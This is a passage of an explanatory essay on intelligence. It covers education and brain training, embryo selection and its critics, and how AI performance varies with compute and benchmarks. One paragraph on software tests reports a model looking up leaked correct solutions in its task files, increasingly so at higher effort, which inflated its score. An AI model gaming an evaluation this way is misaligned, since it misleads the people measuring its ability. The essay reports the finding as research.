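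Multiplying these figures by twelve would not reliably give the effect of a full schooling, because later years may add less than earlier ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this. They also couldn't tell whether education raises g, since most of their sources reported scores on separate tests. Ritchie and two other colleagues had examined that question in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), using Scots tested at age 11 and again at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improves particular skills directly rather than through g.

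### Training working memory

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that a computer exercise could improve fluid reasoning. The exercise, called dual n-back, trains working memory, which holds information in mind during a task. A person sees a square move around a screen while hearing a series of letters, and has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The exercise gets harder as the person improves. Participants trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8 to 19 days, then did better on puzzles they hadn't practised than people who hadn't trained. The participants who trained on the most days improved the most.

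If working memory training raised intelligence, eight hours of practice could improve reasoning in general. But a comparison with people who do nothing can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of expecting to improve. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* therefore compared working memory training with both 20 sessions of a different demanding task and no training. Both trained groups became much better at the task they had practised and kept the improvement for at least six months, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any other test.

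In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found a small benefit. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, analyzed a much larger body of research, covering 21,968 people and including video games, music and chess as well as memory exercises. The average effect on abilities unlike the trained ones was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two IQ points. It fell to zero when they corrected for journals' preference for positive results and used only studies that gave the comparison group another activity.

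Binet was right that people improve at nearly anything they practise, but wrong to assume that these improvements add up to greater general ability. Schooling may work better than such practice because it lasts much longer, at many hundreds of hours a year, and because it teaches language, mathematics and habits of reasoning that apply to many tasks.

### Stable ranks and changing averages

*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that had tested the same people more than once. For 20-year-olds tested five years apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. Preschool children's ranks were much less stable. The correlation falls over very long periods but doesn't disappear. Among Scots who took a test at 11 and again 79 years later, the scores correlated at 0.54.

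Genes contribute a lot to this stability. Tucker-Drob and Briley's *Continuity of genetic and environmental influences on cognition across the life span* (2014) found that genetic factors accounted for almost all of the increase in stability during childhood.

Individual scores can change even with a correlation of 0.76. People who score 115 at age 20 will score about 111 on average at 25, and roughly three in ten of them will score more than ten points above or below that average. Some of this change is due to measurement error.

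People can also keep their ranks while the average changes a lot. If everyone gains ten points, the correlation between the old and new scores is exactly 1. Stable ranks therefore can't show that a population has reached its limit. People can also change ranks while the average stays the same. Even within one person, reasoning and processing speed decline after early adulthood while knowledge continues to grow for decades.

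### Culture, tools and groups

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual brainpower than to learning from each other. He cites a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning by watching someone else. Henrich also describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know which plants to eat or how to prepare them.

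Henrich had proposed a model in 2004 of how a group can accumulate skill that no member could invent alone. Everyone in a generation tries to copy its most skilled elder. Most do worse than the elder, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill in a group of N learners then changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how much learners typically lose in copying and β is how widely their results vary. If α is seven times β, groups of more than about 616 people improve and smaller ones lose skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,670. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost complex tools after rising seas separated them from mainland Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that archaeological evidence does not support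 a general link between population size and complex technology. The mechanism could still work where other conditions are right, and it needs no change in anyone's brain.

Philosophers disagree about whether a tool can be part of a mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address in it, while his friend Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as Inga's memory. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts its contents. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a mind can depend on an object without the object being part of it. Forecasters can predict what Otto can do without settling this dispute, as long as they specify whether he has the notebook.

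Groups may have something like a general factor of their own. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, various tasks such as solving puzzles and making moral judgements together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variance. This factor correlated only weakly, at 0.15, with the members' average intelligence. Groups did better if members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes and shared speaking turns roughly equally.

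Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017, when individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between their groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues found the factor again in data on 1,356 groups, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The factor now looks fairly well supported, at least for short tasks, but the claim that members' intelligence hardly matters does not look well supported.

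### The same AI model under different conditions

An AI model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same while people use it, but its performance can still change a great deal. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 per cent by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to each question. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without that prompt, and many let users choose how much reasoning to pay for.

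In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity problems and varied how many tokens, or pieces of text, they could process before stopping. For each token limit, it estimated the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. The same model could therefore complete tasks about six times as long when given twenty times as many tokens.

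More thinking doesn't always improve a model's answers. On a set of health questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. *ReasonLab* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on added 12.7 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score on multiple-choice questions but only 2.1 to Claude Sonnet 4's. Multiplying the reasoning budget by eight then added about two points at most. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), raising the effort setting from low to high increased an agent's success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 per cent, and the maximum setting brought no measurable further gain.

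Access to information can matter as much as reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on software problems whose files happened to include a record of the correct solutions. The model looked up the solution for 16 per cent of problems at low effort and 75 per cent at very high effort. When the researchers removed the record and restricted internet access, its score at very high effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent, so part of the apparent improvement in problem-solving came from searching more effectively.

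Developers can also run many copies of a model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average. The best of ten agents working separately scored 69.1, and a team of ten that shared notes scored 79.0. Bigger teams were not always better, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts will score roughly

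μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. As in Henrich's model, the gain comes from variation and from keeping the best result, and it grows more and more slowly as N increases. It also depends on being able to tell which result is best. Wang and colleagues used only tasks that a program could score automatically, which excludes much of the work that people do.

A question about how intelligent a model is therefore needs to specify the model's budget, tools, instructions and number of copies. A defender of fixed capacity could reply that the parameters determine how the model performs under every set of conditions, and that this whole pattern is its capacity. That is a reasonable use of the word, and AISI did find that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. But capacity in this sense is a curve showing performance at each budget. If one model's curve is higher than another's at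 every budget, we can rank the two without choosing a budget. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. When Wang and colleagues tested models on a long formal proof in mathematics, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team of ten Qwen agents. However, for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents they could run eight Qwen teams, the best of which scored 52.0, against 47.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

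## What do forecasts of human cognitive enhancement assume?

Most forecasts of cognitive enhancement are about changing the brain itself, not about schooling or tools, which improve what people can do with the brains they already have. Most of the forecasts that give figures are about genes. Parents choosing between embryos need only a way to predict which one is more likely to develop a good brain, not a theory of how such a brain works.

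### Choosing between embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and can test a few cells from each embryo before implanting one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much parents would gain by implanting the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. On average,

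gain = (expected best of n draws) × (spread of predicted IQ among the embryos)

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten adds an average of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) compared with choosing at random.

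| Selection | Expected best, in standard deviations | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | – | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | – | Under 130 |

A spread of 7.5 points requires a very accurate score. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. If a score explained half of it, predicted IQ would have a variance of 112.5 across the population. Siblings differ by about half as much as that, because they share parents, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. No published score explains anywhere near half of the variance. For a score that correlates with IQ at r within families, the spread among siblings is

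15 × r × √½ = 10.6r

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a polygenic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The score's correlation with IQ was therefore about 0.21, and the standard deviation of predicted IQ among sibling embryos was 2.2 points. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real adults, and found that choosing the embryo with the highest score gave an average gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

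Even those figures could be too high if a score predicts less accurately within families. Parents with certain variants may also have more money or more books, and a score built from unrelated people will attribute the effects of both to the variants. Those effects don't help distinguish between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to check whether the sibling with the higher score does better.

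Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, has done this with a much stronger score. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the score correlated at 0.36 within families with a 13-question reasoning test. The test takes only a few minutes, and people's results from two sittings correlate at just 0.61. Herasight applied the standard correction for measurement error, dividing 0.36 by the square root of 0.61, and got 0.46. Adding a smaller sample of American children brought the estimate to 0.45. Outsiders can't fully check the score because the company keeps its method secret.

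The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical. It cites an estimate from a large sibling study that even the best possible score of this type would explain only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families.

| Accuracy of the score | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
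| Karavani and colleagues, by the formula | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Upper limit according to The Infinitesimal | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight, before correction | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Herasight, after correction | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The corrected figure is above the supposed upper limit of 14 per cent, but the two aren't directly comparable. The limit is a share of the variance in test scores, including measurement error, so the same correction would raise it too. The correction seems reasonable here, since parents presumably care about a child's ability and not the score on one short test.

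Companies' advertised gains are consistent with this arithmetic. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, Herasight's online tool shows a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a gain of 3 to 7 points for a rival service, Heliospect, depending mostly on the number of embryos.

Real patients would gain less, because one round of IVF typically yields five usable embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos would give an expected gain of about 3 IQ points, but after these losses the average gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Herasight's score might raise that to between 1 and 2 points.

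The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average intelligence choosing among ten embryos with a genetic score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ. Even on optimistic assumptions about what else the parents know, the child's expected IQ is about 106. There is a 95 per cent chance that the child's actual IQ will be between 88 and 125, and a one-in-four chance that it will be below average. The researchers also looked at 28 large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

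Nobody yet knows how selected embryos will score as adults. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling. Clinics also have no agreed standard for how accurate a polygenic score must be before they use it, and companies face few consequences for misleading advertisements, according to Live Science (2026).

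Forecasting the effect of choosing once among a few embryos requires only modest assumptions about intelligence. The forecast uses IQ as a summary of test performance, so it works whether g is a single cause or the sum of many independent elements. It also doesn't require intelligence to be fixed, since a selected child could still gain from better schooling. But parents do have to decide how much IQ matters compared with other traits. Branwen recommends ranking embryos by a weighted sum of many traits, including the risks of various diseases. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, discusses why most parents don't simply take the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

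### Repeating the selection

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. They thought much larger changes would be possible if scientists could turn embryos' stem cells into sperm and eggs. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes their outline of the procedure. A laboratory would select the best embryos, grow sperm and eggs from their stem cells within about six months, and cross these to make new embryos. It would repeat the cycle until the changes were large enough, and only the final embryos would become children. A reference entry on the method, *iterated embryo selection*, describes it as a possible path to superintelligence.

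Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown in this way, but a human version would have to work reliably many times in a row. The gains would also be smaller than in the 2014 table. At Herasight's corrected accuracy, ten rounds would add at most about 73 points if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would add less, because the embryos become more alike as the favourable variants spread. The score would also become less accurate, because it relies largely on markers near the variants that affect intelligence, and each new mixing of chromosomes separates some markers from those variants.

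A more serious difficulty is that none of the intermediate generations would grow up. Researchers can check a polygenic score against living adults, but after ten rounds of selection they would be relying on it for gene combinations that no adult has ever had.

### Far beyond the human range

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded an embryo-screening company, extrapolated to a person with the favourable version of every relevant genetic variant. He estimated that such a person might be about 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or more than 1,000 IQ points.

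To see where such a number comes from, suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and that everyone has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The average person then has 5,000 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of ½ × √10,000, or 50. Someone with all 10,000 is therefore 5,000/50 = 100 standard deviations above average. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, each genetic standard deviation is worth 10.6 points, so that person's IQ would be about 1,060 points above average. With only 100 variants, the same calculation gives ten standard deviations. Traits that depend on thousands of tiny effects have the most room for improvement, because in nearly everybody the better and worse versions almost cancel out.

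The calculation assumes that effects are additive, so a favourable variant helps as much in a genome that already has 9,999 others as it does in an ordinary one. This seems roughly right within the normal range. Additive models predict the resemblance between relatives fairly well, and Herasight found no sign that its score works differently in richer and poorer families. But the assumption may not hold far outside that range, since almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch.

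Suppose some ability has an average level of 1 and rises by 10 per cent with each standard deviation of favourable variants. A person two standard deviations above average is at 1.20 if the increases add up and 1.21 if they compound. Only a very precise study could tell the two apart. At 100 standard deviations, the additive rule gives 11 and the compounding rule gives about 13,800. A third rule, in which the benefits slowly level off, could fit the same data and give a figure below 3. Because IQ scores come from ranks, the test publisher's choice of scale also affects whether the effects look additive.

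Hsu said it was unclear whether IQ scores mean anything in this range. He was confident only that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived. That claim is about how people rank, so it can be true without the 1,000-point figure, as long as favourable variants continue to help as they accumulate.

### What selective breeding shows

Hsu's best evidence that populations can hold much more potential than any of their members displays comes from plant and animal breeding. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. An experiment in Illinois that began in 1896 raised the oil content of maize from under 5 per cent to about 20 per cent in a hundred generations. Both changes went far beyond the original range of variation.

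Chickens bred to be heavier and grow faster have more leg disorders and heart failure, and breeders have to restrict the parent flock's food to keep it healthy enough to reproduce. Breeders can see these problems because they choose parents from grown animals, and combinations of genes that don't work drop out of the next generation. Repeated embryo selection would have no such check unless people waited for children to grow up between rounds, which would remove its main advantage, speed.

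Weight is also a simpler target than intelligence. From the late 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few errors in a maze and another that made many. After several generations the two lines' error scores barely overlapped. But when L. V. Searle tested them on other tasks in 1949, the "dull" rats often did as well as the "bright" ones or better. Much of the bright rats' success in the maze seemed to come from being keener on food and less afraid of the apparatus. Tryon had bred for whatever helped in his maze, and IQ-based selection would similarly favour whatever raises scores on IQ tests. The danger of selecting for something other than intelligence is smaller with people, because IQ tests cover many tasks and predict success outside the testing room.

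A change that improves learning can also have unwanted effects. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce gives the example of mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene. They learn faster than ordinary mice but are also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests a second genetic change to dull the pain, but accepts that such combinations quickly become hard to manage.

For ordinary embryo selection, the evidence on side effects is fairly reassuring. Herasight compared its score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable links, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It did not find the increase in autistic symptoms that some researchers had expected. But these children were within the normal range, and geneticists don't fully understand what the scores measure even within that range. The Infinitesimal points to a UK Biobank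 result in which the effects of people's own variants on IQ correlated at −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants in their parents. An unidentified bias is probably responsible.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

In a 2009 essay, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggested asking why, if a proposed enhancement is so good, people haven't already evolved that way. If there is no plausible answer, the enhancement is more likely to be useless or to have a hidden drawback. They didn't regard this as an argument against enhancement in general, because the question has several good answers.

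Some of the evolutionary pressures that limited human intelligence may have weakened. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. A larger head also made birth more dangerous before caesareans were safe. Evolution also favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, which is only one of the things people want. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people who carried them had fewer children.

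Evolution may also have been unable to produce some useful changes. If a change takes five mutations and each is harmful without the others, natural selection will remove each one as it arises. Pearce expects the largest gains from changes of this kind, since an engineer can make all five mutations at once. But the engineer has to know which five to make, and selecting on a polygenic score doesn't reveal that, because it favors variants that help on average in ordinary genomes.

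Embryo selection passes Bostrom and Sandberg's test easily. Any of a couple's embryos could have arisen by chance, so choosing one doesn't create a new design, and harmful mutations keep arising that selection hasn't yet had time to remove. Hsu's ideal genome is much harder to defend. Some of its 10,000 changes would reverse recent harmful mutations, but others would undo trade-offs that protect health or fertility, and each change has too small an effect for anyone to tell which kind it is.

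### Drugs and implants

Bostrom and Sandberg's question is also a reason for caution about stimulants. If a small chemical change made everyone think better without drawbacks, the brain could probably have evolved to make that change itself. Stimulants keep people awake and willing to work, which is easy to mistake for better thinking.

Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues measured effort and quality of thought separately in a trial published in 2023. Forty healthy young adults worked on knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each person took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on separate days, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken. On the drugs, people spent longer on each problem and tried more moves, but the moves were less productive and closer to random. The chance of finding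 the best solution didn't change significantly, and the average value of the items people chose fell slightly. Many who did better than average on the placebo did worse than average on a drug. The results show that effort and quality of thought can move in opposite directions, which a single performance score would hide. The trial was small and tested only one kind of problem in people without an attention disorder, so it doesn't show that stimulants never help.

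Brain-computer interfaces have mostly restored lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute through implanted electrodes, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Bostrom doubts that faster connections would do much for healthy people, because the eyes already take in information far faster than anyone can understand it, and people can use their hands and a keyboard without surgery.

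Some evidence suggests that implants could improve thinking more directly. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in a few people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted. By playing back patterns of activity that had accompanied successful remembering, they improved the patients' performance on memory tests by about a third. Improving one kind of memory in patients with a brain disorder is still far from raising general intelligence in healthy people.

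### How far biological enhancement could go

Chalmers thinks that enhancement could begin an intelligence explosion, since enhanced people might find methods of enhancement that nobody can find now. He doubts that this process could go very far while it relies on a biological core, because biological processes are slow and the brain's architecture may set other limits. He expects that people would eventually either replace the core or design entirely new systems. Genetic enhancement also involves a long delay, because a child selected as an embryo this year won't be doing research until the 2050s.

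Pearce is more optimistic about biology, and his forecast doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity. He expects changes to embryos to take hundreds or thousands of years to produce a posthuman intelligence. The faster route would be for adults to edit the genes in their own brains, with the help of specialised AI, and use their improved abilities to plan the next edits. He calls g a "statistical artefact" of culture-bound tests and proposes six requirements for what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence:

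- combining sensations into a unified picture of the world
- having a unified self
- understanding other minds
- telling the important from the trivial
- reasoning in many states of consciousness, including dreams and drug-induced states
- the logical and mathematical skill that IQ tests measure

Pearce thinks faster computers clearly improve only the last of these. In his view, a conventional digital computer can't have a unified conscious mind, however quickly it calculates. This claim depends on his conjecture that the brain binds its experiences through quantum coherence, which he concedes is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that quantum-coherent states in the brain would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too soon to affect thought.

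Pearce's dismissal of g also goes too far, since very different sets of tests produce nearly the same general factor. But his forecast of biological self-improvement doesn't depend on either claim. It requires people to become better at redesigning brains, and to use that skill to become better still. But without some common scale, Pearce can't say how much more intelligent their descendants would be overall. When he predicts children who are "smarter than Einstein", he relies on the kind of ranking he rejects elsewhere.

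### The history of eugenics

Other critics object to the ranking itself. Francis Galton, who thought training soon reaches an inborn limit, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human populations through breeding. Officials in the United States later used intelligence tests to help classify people as "feeble-minded", and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under state eugenics laws.

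The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in 2020 that this history still affects how people think about intelligence. He says the idea that minds can be ranked from lower to higher became influential because it seemed to justify some people ruling others on the basis of class, sex and race. He thinks this idea also helps explain the fear of superintelligent machines, because people who believe that the most intelligent should rule have a special reason to worry about something more intelligent than themselves.

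In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of movements, including transhumanism, that they regard as heirs of eugenics. Part of their evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 list of threats to humanity's future included "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he doubted that these would matter in practice. Apart from this history, Gebru and Torres argue that developers can't properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because they can't specify what it should do.

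Defenders of enhancement reply that the great wrong of eugenics was coercion. The philosopher Nicholas Agar used the term "liberal eugenics" for a system in which parents choose for themselves and the state has no preferred type of person. In 2023, when Gebru and Torres were already making this argument in public, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes accused them of treating a loose collection of people with opposing politics as a single conspiracy. It's also a mistake to reject a claim because of who first made it. Galton's views on breeding don't affect whether test scores correlate or whether a machine could outperform people at research.

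These replies answer the charge that forecasts of enhancement are false or inevitably coercive, but they don't fully answer Cave. Calling someone more intelligent doesn't imply they are worth more, yet writers on enhancement often move quickly from the first claim to the second. In 2001, for example, Julian Savulescu argued that parents have a moral obligation to select the "best" child they could have.

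The benefits would also be unequal even if every parent chose freely and paid the same price, because geneticists built the scores mainly from the DNA of people with European ancestry. Compared with its strength among children of European ancestry, Herasight's score was about 66 per cent as strong among African American children and 59 per cent as strong among East Asian American children, though the second figure comes from only 136 children. If the same ratio held within families, African American parents choosing among ten embryos could expect to gain about 4.8 points instead of 7.3.

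## Do AI systems' abilities vary along a single dimension?

Researchers look for a general factor in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. Factor analysis or principal component analysis then shows how much of the variance a single number for each model can account for. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for

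(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variance. For twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8, this is 82 per cent.

A high figure means that models differ mainly in how good they are overall. Any one model can still be better at some things than at others, as these invented scores show.

| | Competition mathematics | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 75 | 40 |
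| Model C | 90 | 50 |
| Typical person | 10 | 95 |

Across the three models, the two columns correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variance. But every model is far better than a typical person at mathematics and far worse at counting. Factor analysis can't detect this, because it compares each score only with other models' scores on the same benchmark. Real AI systems somewhat resemble this example. They differ from each other mostly along one dimension, but their strengths and weaknesses don't match those of people.

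### Factor analyses from 2023 to 2026

Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first such analysis in 2023, using 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few language models. The factors also overlapped, with comprehension and reasoning correlating at 0.51. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

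In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The models' scores on twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they predate models trained to reason at length.

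Newer samples give similar results. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its database. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test makes little difference. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. In people, g usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

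Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half of the variance. It also describes a second component, which was only borderline significant. Models scored high on this component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component probably reflects Anthropic's priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding agents.

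Krakauer looked for changes over time by dividing models into four periods and analysing the same four benchmarks in each. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

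Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 64 per cent to specialisation, especially the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. The 64 per cent figure is almost worthless as evidence, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60 per cent of the variance on average. A better comparison, which adds a fifth benchmark and uses seven models from each of the two middle periods, shows a fall from 92 to 77 per cent.

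Part of that fall may be due to the benchmarks becoming too easy. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between those two periods, and as models approach full marks, more of the remaining difference between them is noise, which lowers the correlations. Krakauer's tests also didn't confirm a second factor in any period. Zhu's sample is newer and much larger, and its first component still explains 79 per cent of the variance, so the general factor seems to have persisted since reasoning models were introduced.

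Krakauer also subtracted the first component from every model's scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction makes most of them negative. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

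### Release dates, model size and shared data

A sample that covers several years will contain a strong general factor simply because later models are better at nearly everything. Age caused the same problem in the Greek study of children's abilities. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

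To see how large the effect could be, suppose release date accounts for 60 per cent of the variance on each of five benchmarks, and the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Every pair of benchmarks would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for 68 per cent of the variance, even though scores on different benchmarks would be uncorrelated among models of the same age. The 60 per cent figure is realistic, since Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance on his five benchmarks.

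Researchers can remove the trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations remained positive. Zhu extracted three factors and then made a similar adjustment. The largest factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 75 to 60 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges from a slight increase to a fall of 33 percentage points. A general factor therefore remains among models of the same age, but nobody has measured its strength precisely.

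Size could explain much of what remains, because companies release large and small models at the same time. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant general factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. The number of parameters explained almost half of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor is a stand-in for size, and built a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities. Three main factors replaced the dominant one there, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

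That result weakens the case for a general factor less than it appears to. Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for random guessing and for the way progress slows near full marks. Rescaling without adjusting for size produced almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so most of the change seems to come from the rescaling. When Kearns removed the effect of size directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

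Even if model size fully explained the general factor, the factor would still be real. Researchers would have found a cause that raises performance on most tests at once, which psychologists have not done for g. Zhu similarly argues that adjusting for release date removes real progress along with the trend, because newer models are trained on better data with better methods.

The models' shared origins are a more serious problem for these studies. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and point out that many are modified versions of a few base models. Treating them as thousands of independent test-takers in a statistical test will make the results look far more certain than they are. Companies also train their models on much of the same internet text, which could give different models the same strengths and weaknesses.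 Psychologists would have a similar problem if most of their test-takers were siblings who had gone to the same school.

### Which tests researchers include

Factor analysis can only find dimensions along which the sampled models differ. If every model passes a benchmark, or every model fails it, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything. Benchmark designers also look for questions that separate current models, and they drop tests that have become too easy. An ability that all models lack, or all have, will therefore be missing from the results.

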